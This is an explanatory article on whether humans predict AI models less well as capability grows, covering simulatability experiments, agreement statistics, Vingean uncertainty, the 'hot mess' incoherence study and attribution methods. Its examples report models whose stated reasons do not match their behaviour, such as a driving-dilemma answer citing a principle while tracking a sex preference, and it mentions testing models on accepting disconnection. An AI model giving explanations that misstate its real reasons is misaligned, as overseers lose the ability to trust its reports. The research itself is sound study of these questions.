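# Do people predict AI models less well as the models grow more capable?

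## What it means to predict a model

Predicting an AI model means saying in advance which answer it will give, on what grounds, and where it will go wrong. People do this, usually without noticing, whenever they decide whether to give a task to a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out work in ordinary language) and how closely to check the result. Researchers have studied the skill since the late 2010s, first with small programs that sorted records or answered questions about photographs, and later with language models. Over the same years, the models have become far larger and far more accurate. Experiments can test whether people have become worse at predicting them, but the question is hard to state precisely because "predict" can refer to several abilities and "more capable" to several changes.

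In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country, people there seldom eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon. After reading that explanation, nearly everyone would guess that GPT-4 would also answer yes when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, but it answered no.

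A reader who easily guessed the first answer could still have missed the second, because predicting a model can involve four different abilities. *Forward simulation* is predicting a model's answer to an input before seeing it, as when the reader guesses "yes" to the BLT question. *Counterfactual simulation* is predicting the model's answer to a changed version of a question after seeing its answer to the original, as with the pork belly question. *Success prediction* is judging whether a model will get a task right, rather than which answer it will give. The test set lists "yes" as the correct answer to the BLT question, and a reader could have bet on GPT-4 getting it right without knowing anything about Moroccan food. The fourth ability is identifying the reasons behind the model's decision. One way to measure it is *explanation agreement*, the overlap between the parts of an input people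 expect to matter and the parts that drive the decision. In the Casablanca case, the rule about pork looked like the reason, but the second answer suggests it was at most part of it.

The term "forward simulation" comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who wanted to replace intuitions about which models are understandable with experiments on people. In their version, described in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". A person who gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one therefore fails the test. In their counterfactual task, the person had to say what must change in the input for the model to give a different output. The name now refers to a task in which people predict the model's output on inputs that have already been edited. Hase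 and Bansal (2020) used this task in *Evaluating Explainable AI* because it scales better than asking people to invent the edits. They also measured how much explanations changed people's accuracy, which later work calls simulatability gain.

Most experiments use yes/no questions or short lists of options because free text is harder to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an observer may be able to infer that a news summary will mention the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics but has almost no hope of predicting the sentence that mentions it. With free text, the observer can only predict what the answer will contain. A model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so sometimes the best available prediction is a percentage.

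An early experiment with a question-answering program illustrates the difference between predicting a model's answer, predicting whether it will be correct, and understanding the reason for it. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) introduced online workers to a model nicknamed Vicki, which answered questions about photographs by choosing from a thousand stock answers. Some workers guessed Vicki's exact answer, while others guessed only whether it would be right. Vicki often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. A worker who has noticed this can predict the answer without looking at the photograph, but has to look to judge whether the answer is correct. A worker who thinks Vicki detected a dry pavement will also predict "no", but will be wrong about why Vicki gives that answer.

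Practice improved exact guesses more than right-or-wrong guesses. Workers who had received feedback on fifty examples guessed the exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for workers without feedback. On the right-or-wrong task, the score rose from 63% to 76%. These gains differ partly because a guess among a thousand answers has much more room to improve than a guess between two.

Success prediction can also be easier than forward simulation. Someone who asks a model with a calculator to multiply two nine-digit numbers can be confident that the answer will be correct without knowing what it will be.

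The difference between predicting a model's answer to a question and predicting its answer to a changed version should worry people most, because success at the first gives false confidence about the second. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which staying on course kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. The men die in both versions, which fits a preference for saving women much better than a principle against taking action. An observer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the first answer correctly and the second incorrectly.

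*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) demonstrates this mathematically by constructing two internal models of the world that an AI agent might have. Both are consistent with everything an observer has seen the agent do, but they favour opposite decisions once an intervention fixes one of the variables. Even an observer who has predicted the agent perfectly in familiar situations can't tell which of the two it has. Someone who knows an AI model's reasons may also be unable to predict its answer. For example, a person might correctly believe that a model weighs age heavily when it judges whether a patient has heart disease, and still not know what it will conclude about a 48-year-old with normal cholesterol.

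### What "more capable" can mean

When a company releases a new model, the parameter count, task accuracy and amount of post-training tend to rise together, but any one of them can easily change without the others. The parameter count is the number of adjustable values set during training, and it is what people usually mean by a model's size. Task accuracy is the share of some set of tasks that the model gets right. Post-training is everything done after the initial stage of learning to predict text, such as instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs).

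A smaller model, for instance, can be more accurate than a larger one. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-Nano reproduced computer users' attitudes to security and privacy better than the larger GPT-4.1 did, and that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did better than Gemini-2.5-Flash.

A model's accuracy can also change while its parameters stay the same. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) discusses a question that several models got wrong, which is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put a version of the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six different prompts, twenty times each. The model never answered the bare question correctly. Its accuracy rose to 85% with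 a template that made it set out the situation and the task before answering, to 95% when Jo added details about the user and the car to that template, and to 100% with a prompt that combined all the layers Jo was testing.

There is no strong reason to expect size, accuracy and post-training to affect predictability in the same way. A larger parameter count does not by itself make behaviour harder to predict. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people predicted how 25 algorithms would rank social media posts. They predicted some rankings built on language models well, but did little better than chance on some that only counted words. Their success depended on whether the ranking followed a single familiar concept that they applied in the same way as the algorithm. Higher accuracy brings a model's answers closer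 to the truth, which makes them easier to predict for people who know the truth. Post-training can change a model's answers to questions that have no correct answer, such as the driving dilemma, without changing its size or test scores.

A trend across sizes within one family of models, all trained alike, is weak evidence about how two equally large models with different post-training compare. Comparisons across whatever models are on the market are worse, because the models differ in many ways at once. *Last Step Matters* (2026) had this problem with a related question, how well a model's stated confidence partway through a long task forecasts failure. Of five models, the smallest gave the least informative early confidence and the largest gave the most, but the three in between followed no order. The models also differed in architecture and training procedure, so the paper claims no systematic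 link with scale.

### Agreement without insight

An easy way to predict a model is to answer the question oneself and assume the model is right. This requires no knowledge of the model, and its success rate depends on how accurate the model is. It is therefore the main way to go wrong when measuring whether predictability changes with capability.

Take yes/no questions. Suppose the person is right with probability $h$, the model is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent, meaning that the person's mistake on a question makes the model's mistake there neither more nor less likely. They give the same answer when both are right, which happens with probability $hm$, or when both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-h)(1-m)$, since on a yes/no question two wrong answers must match. The chance that the person "predicts" the model is therefore

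$$A = hm + (1-h)(1-m).$$

As the model improves, $A$ changes at the rate $2h-1$. This rate is positive for a person who is right more than half the time, zero for a person who guesses at random between two answers, and negative for a person who is right less than half the time because the questions systematically mislead them. The table shows how $A$ changes when a model that is right on 60% of questions is replaced by one that is right on 95%.

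| Person's own accuracy ($h$) | Agreement at $m = 0.60$ | Agreement at $m = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

An experimenter who recruited well-informed people would report that the stronger model is 14 points more predictable, but 7 points less predictable on questions that exploit a popular misconception. Nobody has learned anything about either model in either case. (The turning point is lower with more than two options. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly, agreement rises with $m$ for anyone who is right more than a quarter of the time.) The car wash is the extreme case, because a person who knows that one has to drive has $h = 1$, so agreement equals $m$. That person would always mispredict Claude on Jo's barest prompt and always predict it correctly on the fullest.

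Success prediction has a similar problem, since a person who always predicts that the model will be right scores exactly $m$. For Vicki, that strategy scored 58%, and workers without feedback scored only five points higher, at 63%. For a model that is right on 95% of questions, the same strategy would score 95%.

Real errors are not independent, because some questions are hard for everybody. If $c$ is the covariance between the person being right and the model being right, the agreement becomes $A + 2c$. This extra term carries real information about whether the model stumbles where people stumble, which is the matter of difficulty concordance. To isolate it, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who were comparing people with image classifiers, subtract the agreement expected by chance and rescale:

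$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - A}{1 - A}.$$

A $\kappa$ of zero means that two observers agree no more than their accuracies imply. The correction for accuracy is large. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items, so raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy". *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the same idea to comparisons between language models, using the probabilities they assign to answers.

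However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that $\kappa$ can never be high between two observers of very different accuracy. For the person with $h = 0.7$, agreement with the 60% model can be at most 0.90, which limits $\kappa$ to 0.78. With the 95% model, agreement can be at most 0.75 and $\kappa$ at most 0.22. So $\kappa$ could fall steeply as capability rises, even if the two sets of errors overlapped as much as the accuracies allowed at every level of capability.

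It is unclear whether instructions can stop people from giving their own answer instead of predicting the model's. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, emphatically told their 28 participants to guess the answer of a "robot" (in fact GPT-4) and not to give their own opinion. This is good practice, but it is hard to know how well people followed it. The nearest evidence comes from studying models as predictors. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of smaller text classifiers. On film reviews, the predictors almost always gave the true label, regardless of the examples or explanations they received. Explicitly telling them to simulate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. These predictors were fairly small (up to 15 billion parameters)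 and did not reason step by step, and people may well behave differently.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A test of whether capability itself makes models harder to predict would put the same questions in the same wording to every model, and would either use the same predictors for every model or assign predictors at random. It would ask each question several times, so that variation in a model's answers is not counted as the predictor's error. Predictors would also need equal practice with each model. The workers who predicted Vicki gained 30 points from fifty rounds of feedback, so a model that people have used for a year would look more predictable than one released last week. The models should differ in one respect at a time, for example several sizes with the same post-training, or one base model with two kinds of post-training.

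The predictors should also answer every question themselves, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether they are predicting the model's answer or just giving their own. The informative questions are those where a person expects the model's answer to differ from their own, and it does. A study plan registered on AsPredicted, a site where researchers post their hypotheses in advance, takes this approach with GPT-4o on ten questions about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. It tests whether people's predictions of the model track their own choices, and whether those predictions are closer to average human behaviour than to the model's. Such questions have no correct answer, so $h$ and $m$ don't apply, but a similar problem remains. If the model happens to share people's preferences, people who merely project their own onto it will seem to predict it well.

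Accuracy is the hardest thing to hold fixed, since it is part of what "more capable" means. Hase and Bansal chose items so that the model is right on half of them. In the formula above, $m = 0.5$ gives $A = 0.5$ for every value of $h$, so answering the question oneself no longer helps. Poché and colleagues balanced their items in the same way and now recommend over-sampling errors, but on several of their datasets a predictor that had seen only the task description and the names of the categories still scored above 0.7. Always giving the true label would have scored 0.5, so the predictor must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, apparently by making the same mistakes itself. When Poché and colleagues hid the category names, a sham explanation that only revealed which category was which beat every genuine method.

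Balancing is also harder with two models, because they fail on different questions. One solution is to draw equal numbers of questions from four groups: both models right, both wrong, only the weaker right, and only the stronger right. Each model then gets half of the same questions right. This requires a very large pool. Finding a hundred errors takes about 250 questions at 60% accuracy and about 2,000 at 95%, and questions that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong are rarer still and probably unusual. People's scores on such a set would also be a poor measure of how often a model surprises them in ordinary use, where most of its answers are right. No published study appears to have met all these conditions with human predictors and a range of models up to the current frontier.

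## Why a more capable model might be harder to predict

AI models might become harder to predict as they improve for two main reasons. First, anyone who could foresee every move of a better player could play just as well, so a model that reasons better than its observers must sometimes surprise them. Second, more capable models may vary more when they answer the same question several times, and insight doesn't help an observer guess the result of a random draw. The first argument is valid but rules out less than it appears to, and the second depends on measurements, which so far are mixed.

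### The better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human being with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that said "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do without being that clever. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, starts from this anecdote and applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. The argument has four steps:

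1. If a person could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, they could play chess by always making the predicted move.
2. Anyone who did this would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
3. Deep Blue plays better than the person.
4. So the person can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the conditions that the game is too complicated for perfect play and that the person predicts "without machine aid". A reader commenting on that page objected that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true in principle, though it would take impossibly long. The argument still holds, because anyone with time to do the calculations could also use them to win. So "plays better" has to mean better than the person can play with the time and tools they have for predicting.

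The conclusion is weak as it stands, since a person who missed one move in a thousand would satisfy it. For questions with right answers, the same reasoning gives a number. Suppose a model is right on a fraction $m$ of questions, and a person who uses everything they know, including what they know about the model, can be right on at most a fraction $h$. Suppose also that the person predicts the model's answer correctly with probability $P$. They could hand in their predictions as their own answers. Those answers would be right whenever the model is right and the prediction is accurate, which happens at least $m-(1-P)$ of the time. As the person can't do better than $h$, it follows that

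$$P \le 1-(m-h).$$

Someone who can get 70% of questions right could therefore predict the answers of a 95%-accurate model on at most 75% of those questions. The limit falls to 70% for a perfect model, and there is no limit for a model that is no better than the person. In this sense, capability makes prediction harder, because once a model is more accurate than the person predicting it, each further percentage point of accuracy lowers the person's best possible score by one point.

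People's actual scores can still rise as the limit falls. By the agreement formula given earlier, a person with 70% accuracy who uses their own answer to each yes/no question as the prediction will match a 95% accurate model more often than a 60% accurate one. Over that range the limit falls from 100% to 75%, but the person's score stays below it, so the drop has no effect. In chess, people mispredict far more moves than the argument requires, because many positions offer several moves of about equal value, and failing to guess which one a program will pick has little to do with who is stronger.

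*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof covers only predictions that are both precise and consistent. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still beat chance. He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between predictor and predicted, but gives no data for this. The inequality above supports the weaker claim that the *minimum* rate of wrong predictions grows with the gap in accuracy. Experiments are needed to find out whether the actual rate does too.

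### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Someone about to play Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing. Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty": as a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of how the game will end.

Suppose a person playing chess against Deep Blue writes down a probability for every legal move before each of its turns. These probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even if the person knows nothing about which move is coming. If there are twenty legal moves and the person gives each a 5% chance, exactly one in twenty will happen. Now suppose a second program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to those probabilities. The forecast on every turn is the same for both programs, yet the person should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

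Deep Blue plays whichever move its search scores highest, so if it makes a move that the person thought unlikely, that move must have scored above the ones they thought were better. The person has probably overlooked something, and their position is worse than they believed. When RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, it has usually just drawn a bad move at random. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

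A test that scores people only on predicting exact moves would make the two programs look equally unpredictable. Forward simulation, where people predict a model's exact answer, has the same limitation. For example, a programmer who asks a strong model to repair some code may not know which lines it will change but still be right to expect that the code will work afterwards.

However, people can confidently predict the outcome only if they know which outcome the system's choices favour. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its criterion for choosing moves, whereas a language model's developers reward some outputs during training and then infer from its behaviour what it has learned to favour. If they infer wrongly, a more capable model is no more likely to produce the outcome they expect, and may produce a different one more reliably.

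People can also predict what a superior system won't do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a top chess program might play, but knows that it won't knock over the board. Yampolskiy discusses similar arguments about far more capable systems. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics let people rule out some possibilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that people could predict a good deal from the values of whoever builds such a system, and that competing systems would follow ordinary economic logic in some respects. Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by fixed rules, offer a mathematical parallel. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that people can't predict every cell in some of these grids without running every step, but can predict the grid's behavior if they ignore small-scale detail.

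The argument also doesn't apply where people already know the best answer. In noughts and crosses, a perfect program can surprise an experienced opponent only by its choice between equally good moves. The same goes for a large share of what people ask language models, such as questions whose answers they know or could easily work out. In these cases $h$ is as high as $m$, so the inequality sets no limit. The limit applies to questions that the model gets right and the person doesn't, and there are more of these when the model is more capable.

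A system can surprise people without being better than them. Arbital points out that a program could search parts of a problem that people find hard to think about and still perform worse than they do. Some surprises would then disappear as the program became more capable, and the argument doesn't show whether a real model would become more or less surprising overall as it improves.

### Answers that change from run to run

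The argument from variation starts from the fact that language models usually produce text by drawing each word at random from a set of probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. Suppose that a model gives answer $k$ to some question on a fraction $p_k$ of runs. An observer who guesses answer $k$ is right with probability $p_k$. Mixing guesses doesn't help. If the observer guesses answer $k$ with probability $q_k$, they are right with probability

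$$\sum_k q_k\,p_k \le \max_k p_k,$$

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If the model gives its most common answer on 70% of runs, no single guess can be right more often than 70% of the time. Over a set of questions the ceiling is the average of these shares, so a model that never varies on half of the questions and has a 70% favourite on the rest has a ceiling of 85%.

This limit is the same for everybody, unlike the limit from ability. It applies even to the model's developers, who can inspect every parameter, unless they also know the random draws. The only way to avoid it is to change the task, for instance by asking observers for a percentage, because an answer such as "yes on 70% of runs" can be exactly right.

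Variation between runs makes capable models less predictable only if they vary more than weaker ones. On questions with one correct answer, high accuracy limits this variation. A model that is right on 95% of runs for every question gives the same answer at least 95% of the time, and a perfect model doesn't vary at all. On a yes/no question, a model varies most when it is right on half of its runs, which makes its answer as hard to predict as a coin toss. If it is always right or always wrong, someone who knows which can predict it perfectly. As a model improves on a fixed set of questions, it may pass through the unpredictable middle stage on each of them and then become predictable again. But people don't keep giving models the same questions. If they give each new model harder work, at the edge of what it can do, they will keep using models at the stage where answers vary most.

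Long tasks are also harder to predict because small variations compound. A model that takes its most common action 99% of the time at each step will follow its most common path through a hundred steps in only 37% of runs. It may well reach the same result by another route, so this again limits how well people can predict its actions, but not necessarily the outcome.

Variation can even be a sign of skill. A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique discussed below, pointed out that the best strategy in some games is random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors picks each option at random with equal probability, so nobody can expect to guess its next move more than a third of the time.

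### The hot mess theory

The idea that more intelligent systems behave less consistently gained attention through an informal survey of fourteen scientists, one of whom took two roles. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), the machine learning researcher who ran the survey, called the idea the "hot mess theory of intelligence". Four participants listed sixty entries in total: AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well one could explain an entry's behaviour as the pursuit of a single consistent set of goals. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

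The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein treated the results as a pilot study and cautioned that sensible actions look incoherent to somebody who doesn't understand them. Crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but because they are smarter, people understand fewer of their actions. If so, the survey measured how hard people find it to follow each entity's behaviour, which is closer to the better-player argument than to a claim about randomness. The survey also collected only opinions and didn't test whether people could predict what the entities would do.

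Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced the opinions with measurements. They ran models many times on the same tasks and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is the share of the total that comes from scatter:

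$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{sum of variance over all questions}}{\text{sum of error over all questions}}.$$

At 0, every mistake is a consistent one. At 1, the model's average answer is correct and all of its error is scatter.

The measure is easiest to understand for tasks that a model either passes or fails. If a model passes a task on a fraction $a$ of its runs, its error is $1-a$, which is the sum of its squared bias, $(1-a)^2$, and its variance, $a(1-a)$. Dividing the variance summed across tasks by the error summed across tasks gives the probability that a model that has just failed a task would pass it on a second try. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic measure of distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) instead of squares, but report that squared distances gave similar results.

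A model can make fewer errors while its error incoherence rises. In this invented example, two models answer the same hundred yes/no questions.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always right | 40 | 88 |
| Questions right on half of runs | 30 | 10 |
| Questions always wrong | 30 | 2 |
| Average error | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Squared bias | 0.375 | 0.045 |
| Variance | 0.075 | 0.025 |
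| Error incoherence | 17% | 36% |
| Best possible score for predicting answers | 85% | 95% |

The newer model is more predictable overall. Its answers vary on fewer questions, and an observer who knew everything about it except the random draws could predict 95% of its answers, compared with 85% for the older model. But its errors are harder to predict. The older model makes 45 errors in an average run through the questions, and the observer could list 30 of them in advance because they fall on questions it always gets wrong. The newer model makes seven errors in an average run, and the observer could list only two.

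Error incoherence therefore doesn't measure how unpredictable a model is, although the name can suggest that it does. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error counts as incoherent, even though it makes very little error. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. Both models would be very easy to predict. The critique's main complaint is that the “Hot Mess” paper and its blog post switch from this technical meaning to the everyday one, in which an incoherent agent pursues no consistent goal and so poses a different kind of danger.

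One of the paper's authors replied to the critique, agreeing that the term had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and revised it to state that the measure concerns the make-up of a model's errors, not their number. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the ICLR conference's listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the older word.

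### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. These were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, but much stronger ones have since replaced them. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general knowledge questions (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and responded to questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each item at least thirty times. On GPQA and MMLU, the thirty attempts were three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt rather than chance.

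Some answers varied a great deal. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, so an observer could hardly predict its answer better than chance. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set.

Their most consistent finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. They measured length by how much text the model wrote on average before answering, or by how many actions it took when repairing software. The finding held for every model and type of task, though the strength of the effect differed. On the science questions, the Qwen3 models of different sizes showed nearly the same relationship between reasoning length and variance's share of the error, even though the larger ones got more answers right.

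Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern, and the measured rise in incoherence doesn't show that long reasoning causes the variation. The rise is still informative. A commenter under the critique thought it trivial because models make more mistakes on complex tasks, but more mistakes don't necessarily mean that variance accounts for more of the error. A mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias. With pass/fail scoring, a model that passes each task in a set on 80% of its runs has an error incoherence of 80%. On a harder set, where it passes each task on only 30% of its runs, it makes more mistakes but its error incoherence is 30%.

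To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Splitting software repair attempts by number of actions gave the same result. Another critic has objected that the questions themselves could still explain this. For many questions, short reasoning may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while long reasoning could lead to any of them. The experiment can't rule this out. Which explanation is right matters little for predicting a model, because in either case long reasoning is a sign that its answer may be different next time.

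Long reasoning is a warning that people can't easily anticipate, though. Human experts' difficulty ratings for the science questions poorly predicted how long the models would reason, while the models' reasoning lengths correlated with one another. Long reasoning that arose by itself had a different effect from reasoning lengthened through the settings that OpenAI and Anthropic provide. Raising those settings improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model but Claude Sonnet 4.

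The results on model size bear more directly on whether capability reduces predictability, but they are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest group, with a lot of noise. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error. The results were similar for the science questions and for Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, except that Llama 3's error incoherence did not rise on the hardest general knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

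*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's abstract selectively emphasizes the settings where larger models were more incoherent. For Gemma 3, error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose slightly in the other. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three kinds of evidence on scale show a clear rise and that the third is mixed. The two clear cases are the 2023 survey, whose results the paper reprints, and an experiment on very small purpose-built models. Only the mixed evidence comes from measuring language models. The critics have the stronger argument, and the revised summary by Hägele and colleagues now describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent".

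In the experiment with purpose-built models, Hägele and colleagues trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a simple optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The networks learned from 20,000 example paths, predicting each step as a string of digits. The team then ran them for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 new starting points. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank much faster than variance as size increased, so error incoherence rose. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

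However, this result is only weak evidence about variation between runs, because the networks always chose the most probable digit, so the same starting point would give the same path every time. The variance comes from differences between starting points, and an observer with a copy of the network could perfectly predict the path from each one. A person without a copy might find scattered endpoints harder to guess than endpoints that always miss in the same way, but the larger networks also missed by less.

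These measurements don't show that variation makes more capable models less predictable overall. On the same questions, the larger language models made fewer errors, and their variance fell even on the hardest group, though more slowly than their bias. Sohl-Dickstein's reply rests on the expectation that people will give smarter models longer and more complex tasks. That is plausible, and it would mean that people face more variable errors even if each new model is steadier than the last on any given task. Hägele and colleagues didn't measure whether people's requests get harder as models improve.

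People can also reduce the variation by running a model several times and combining the results. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected, while bias stayed the same. A majority vote similarly raises the ceiling on how well people can predict the answer. If a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question on 70% of its runs, the majority of five runs will be "yes" 84% of the time, and the majority of fifteen 95% of the time. Voting makes the model's most common answer more dependable even when that answer is wrong. Combining runs is hard when a model acts in the world, because people usually can't undo actions such as deleting a file or sending an email.

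## Whether models decide for the reasons people expect

To measure explanation agreement, researchers give every word in an input two scores, one for how much people expected it to matter and one for how much it affected the model's output. They check how closely the two sets of scores match.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The text "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" is contradicted by "There are ten children playing", and people highlighted "five" and "ten" as the reason. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo listed "children" and "ten". The two lists share one of three distinct words, so their overlap, measured as intersection over union, is 1/3. Meta's Llama-3-8B listed "children"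 and "playing", which gives an overlap of zero. When words are given graded scores, researchers usually calculate a correlation instead.

### Finding the words that moved a model

A model's own list of reasons can be wrong, as GPT-4's remark about pork was. Attribution methods use the model's behaviour or internal calculations to estimate which words were important to its decision.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called *integrated gradients*. It starts from a blank input, the baseline, which for text means replacing the numbers that represent each word with zeros. It then fades in the real input in small steps. At each step it measures how much a tiny change in each word's numbers would change the model's output, and it adds up these effects along the way:

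$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the model's output (for example, the probability it gives to "contradiction"), $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the blank baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). The scores add up to the model's output on the real input minus its output on the baseline.

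The fading matters because a model's output can level off. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger input. If the input is 2, a tiny change to it doesn't affect the output, so a method that measures only the effect of such changes would give the input a score of 0. Integrated gradients includes the rise from 0 to 1, so it gives the input a score of 1.

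*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for estimating how much each word in a text affects a model's output without access to the model's internals. LIME makes many copies of the text with words deleted at random and records the model's output for each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the output from the words still present, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. Each word's weight in the sum is the estimate of its importance.

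Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that sorted internet posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the program relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A person who assumed that the program went by religious content would have predicted most of its answers, even though they misunderstood nearly all of its reasons. The program was a small, old-fashioned classifier, so a model doesn't need to be large or advanced to decide for reasons people don't expect.

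Attribution methods can also disagree with each other. If a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, and its inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while a method from the economics of cost sharing splits the credit equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

### The evidence for a decline

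The claim that larger models decide for less expected reasons comes largely from *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020). The paper took people's expectations from a dataset that *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) had built by paying online workers to fool a model. Each worker was given a passage and had to write a sentence whose relation to the passage the model would misjudge. Workers who succeeded explained why their answer was right and why the model might have missed it. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, and the model wrongly judged that this neither followed from the passage nor contradicted it. The worker suspected that the word "believe" had made the sentence look ambiguous.

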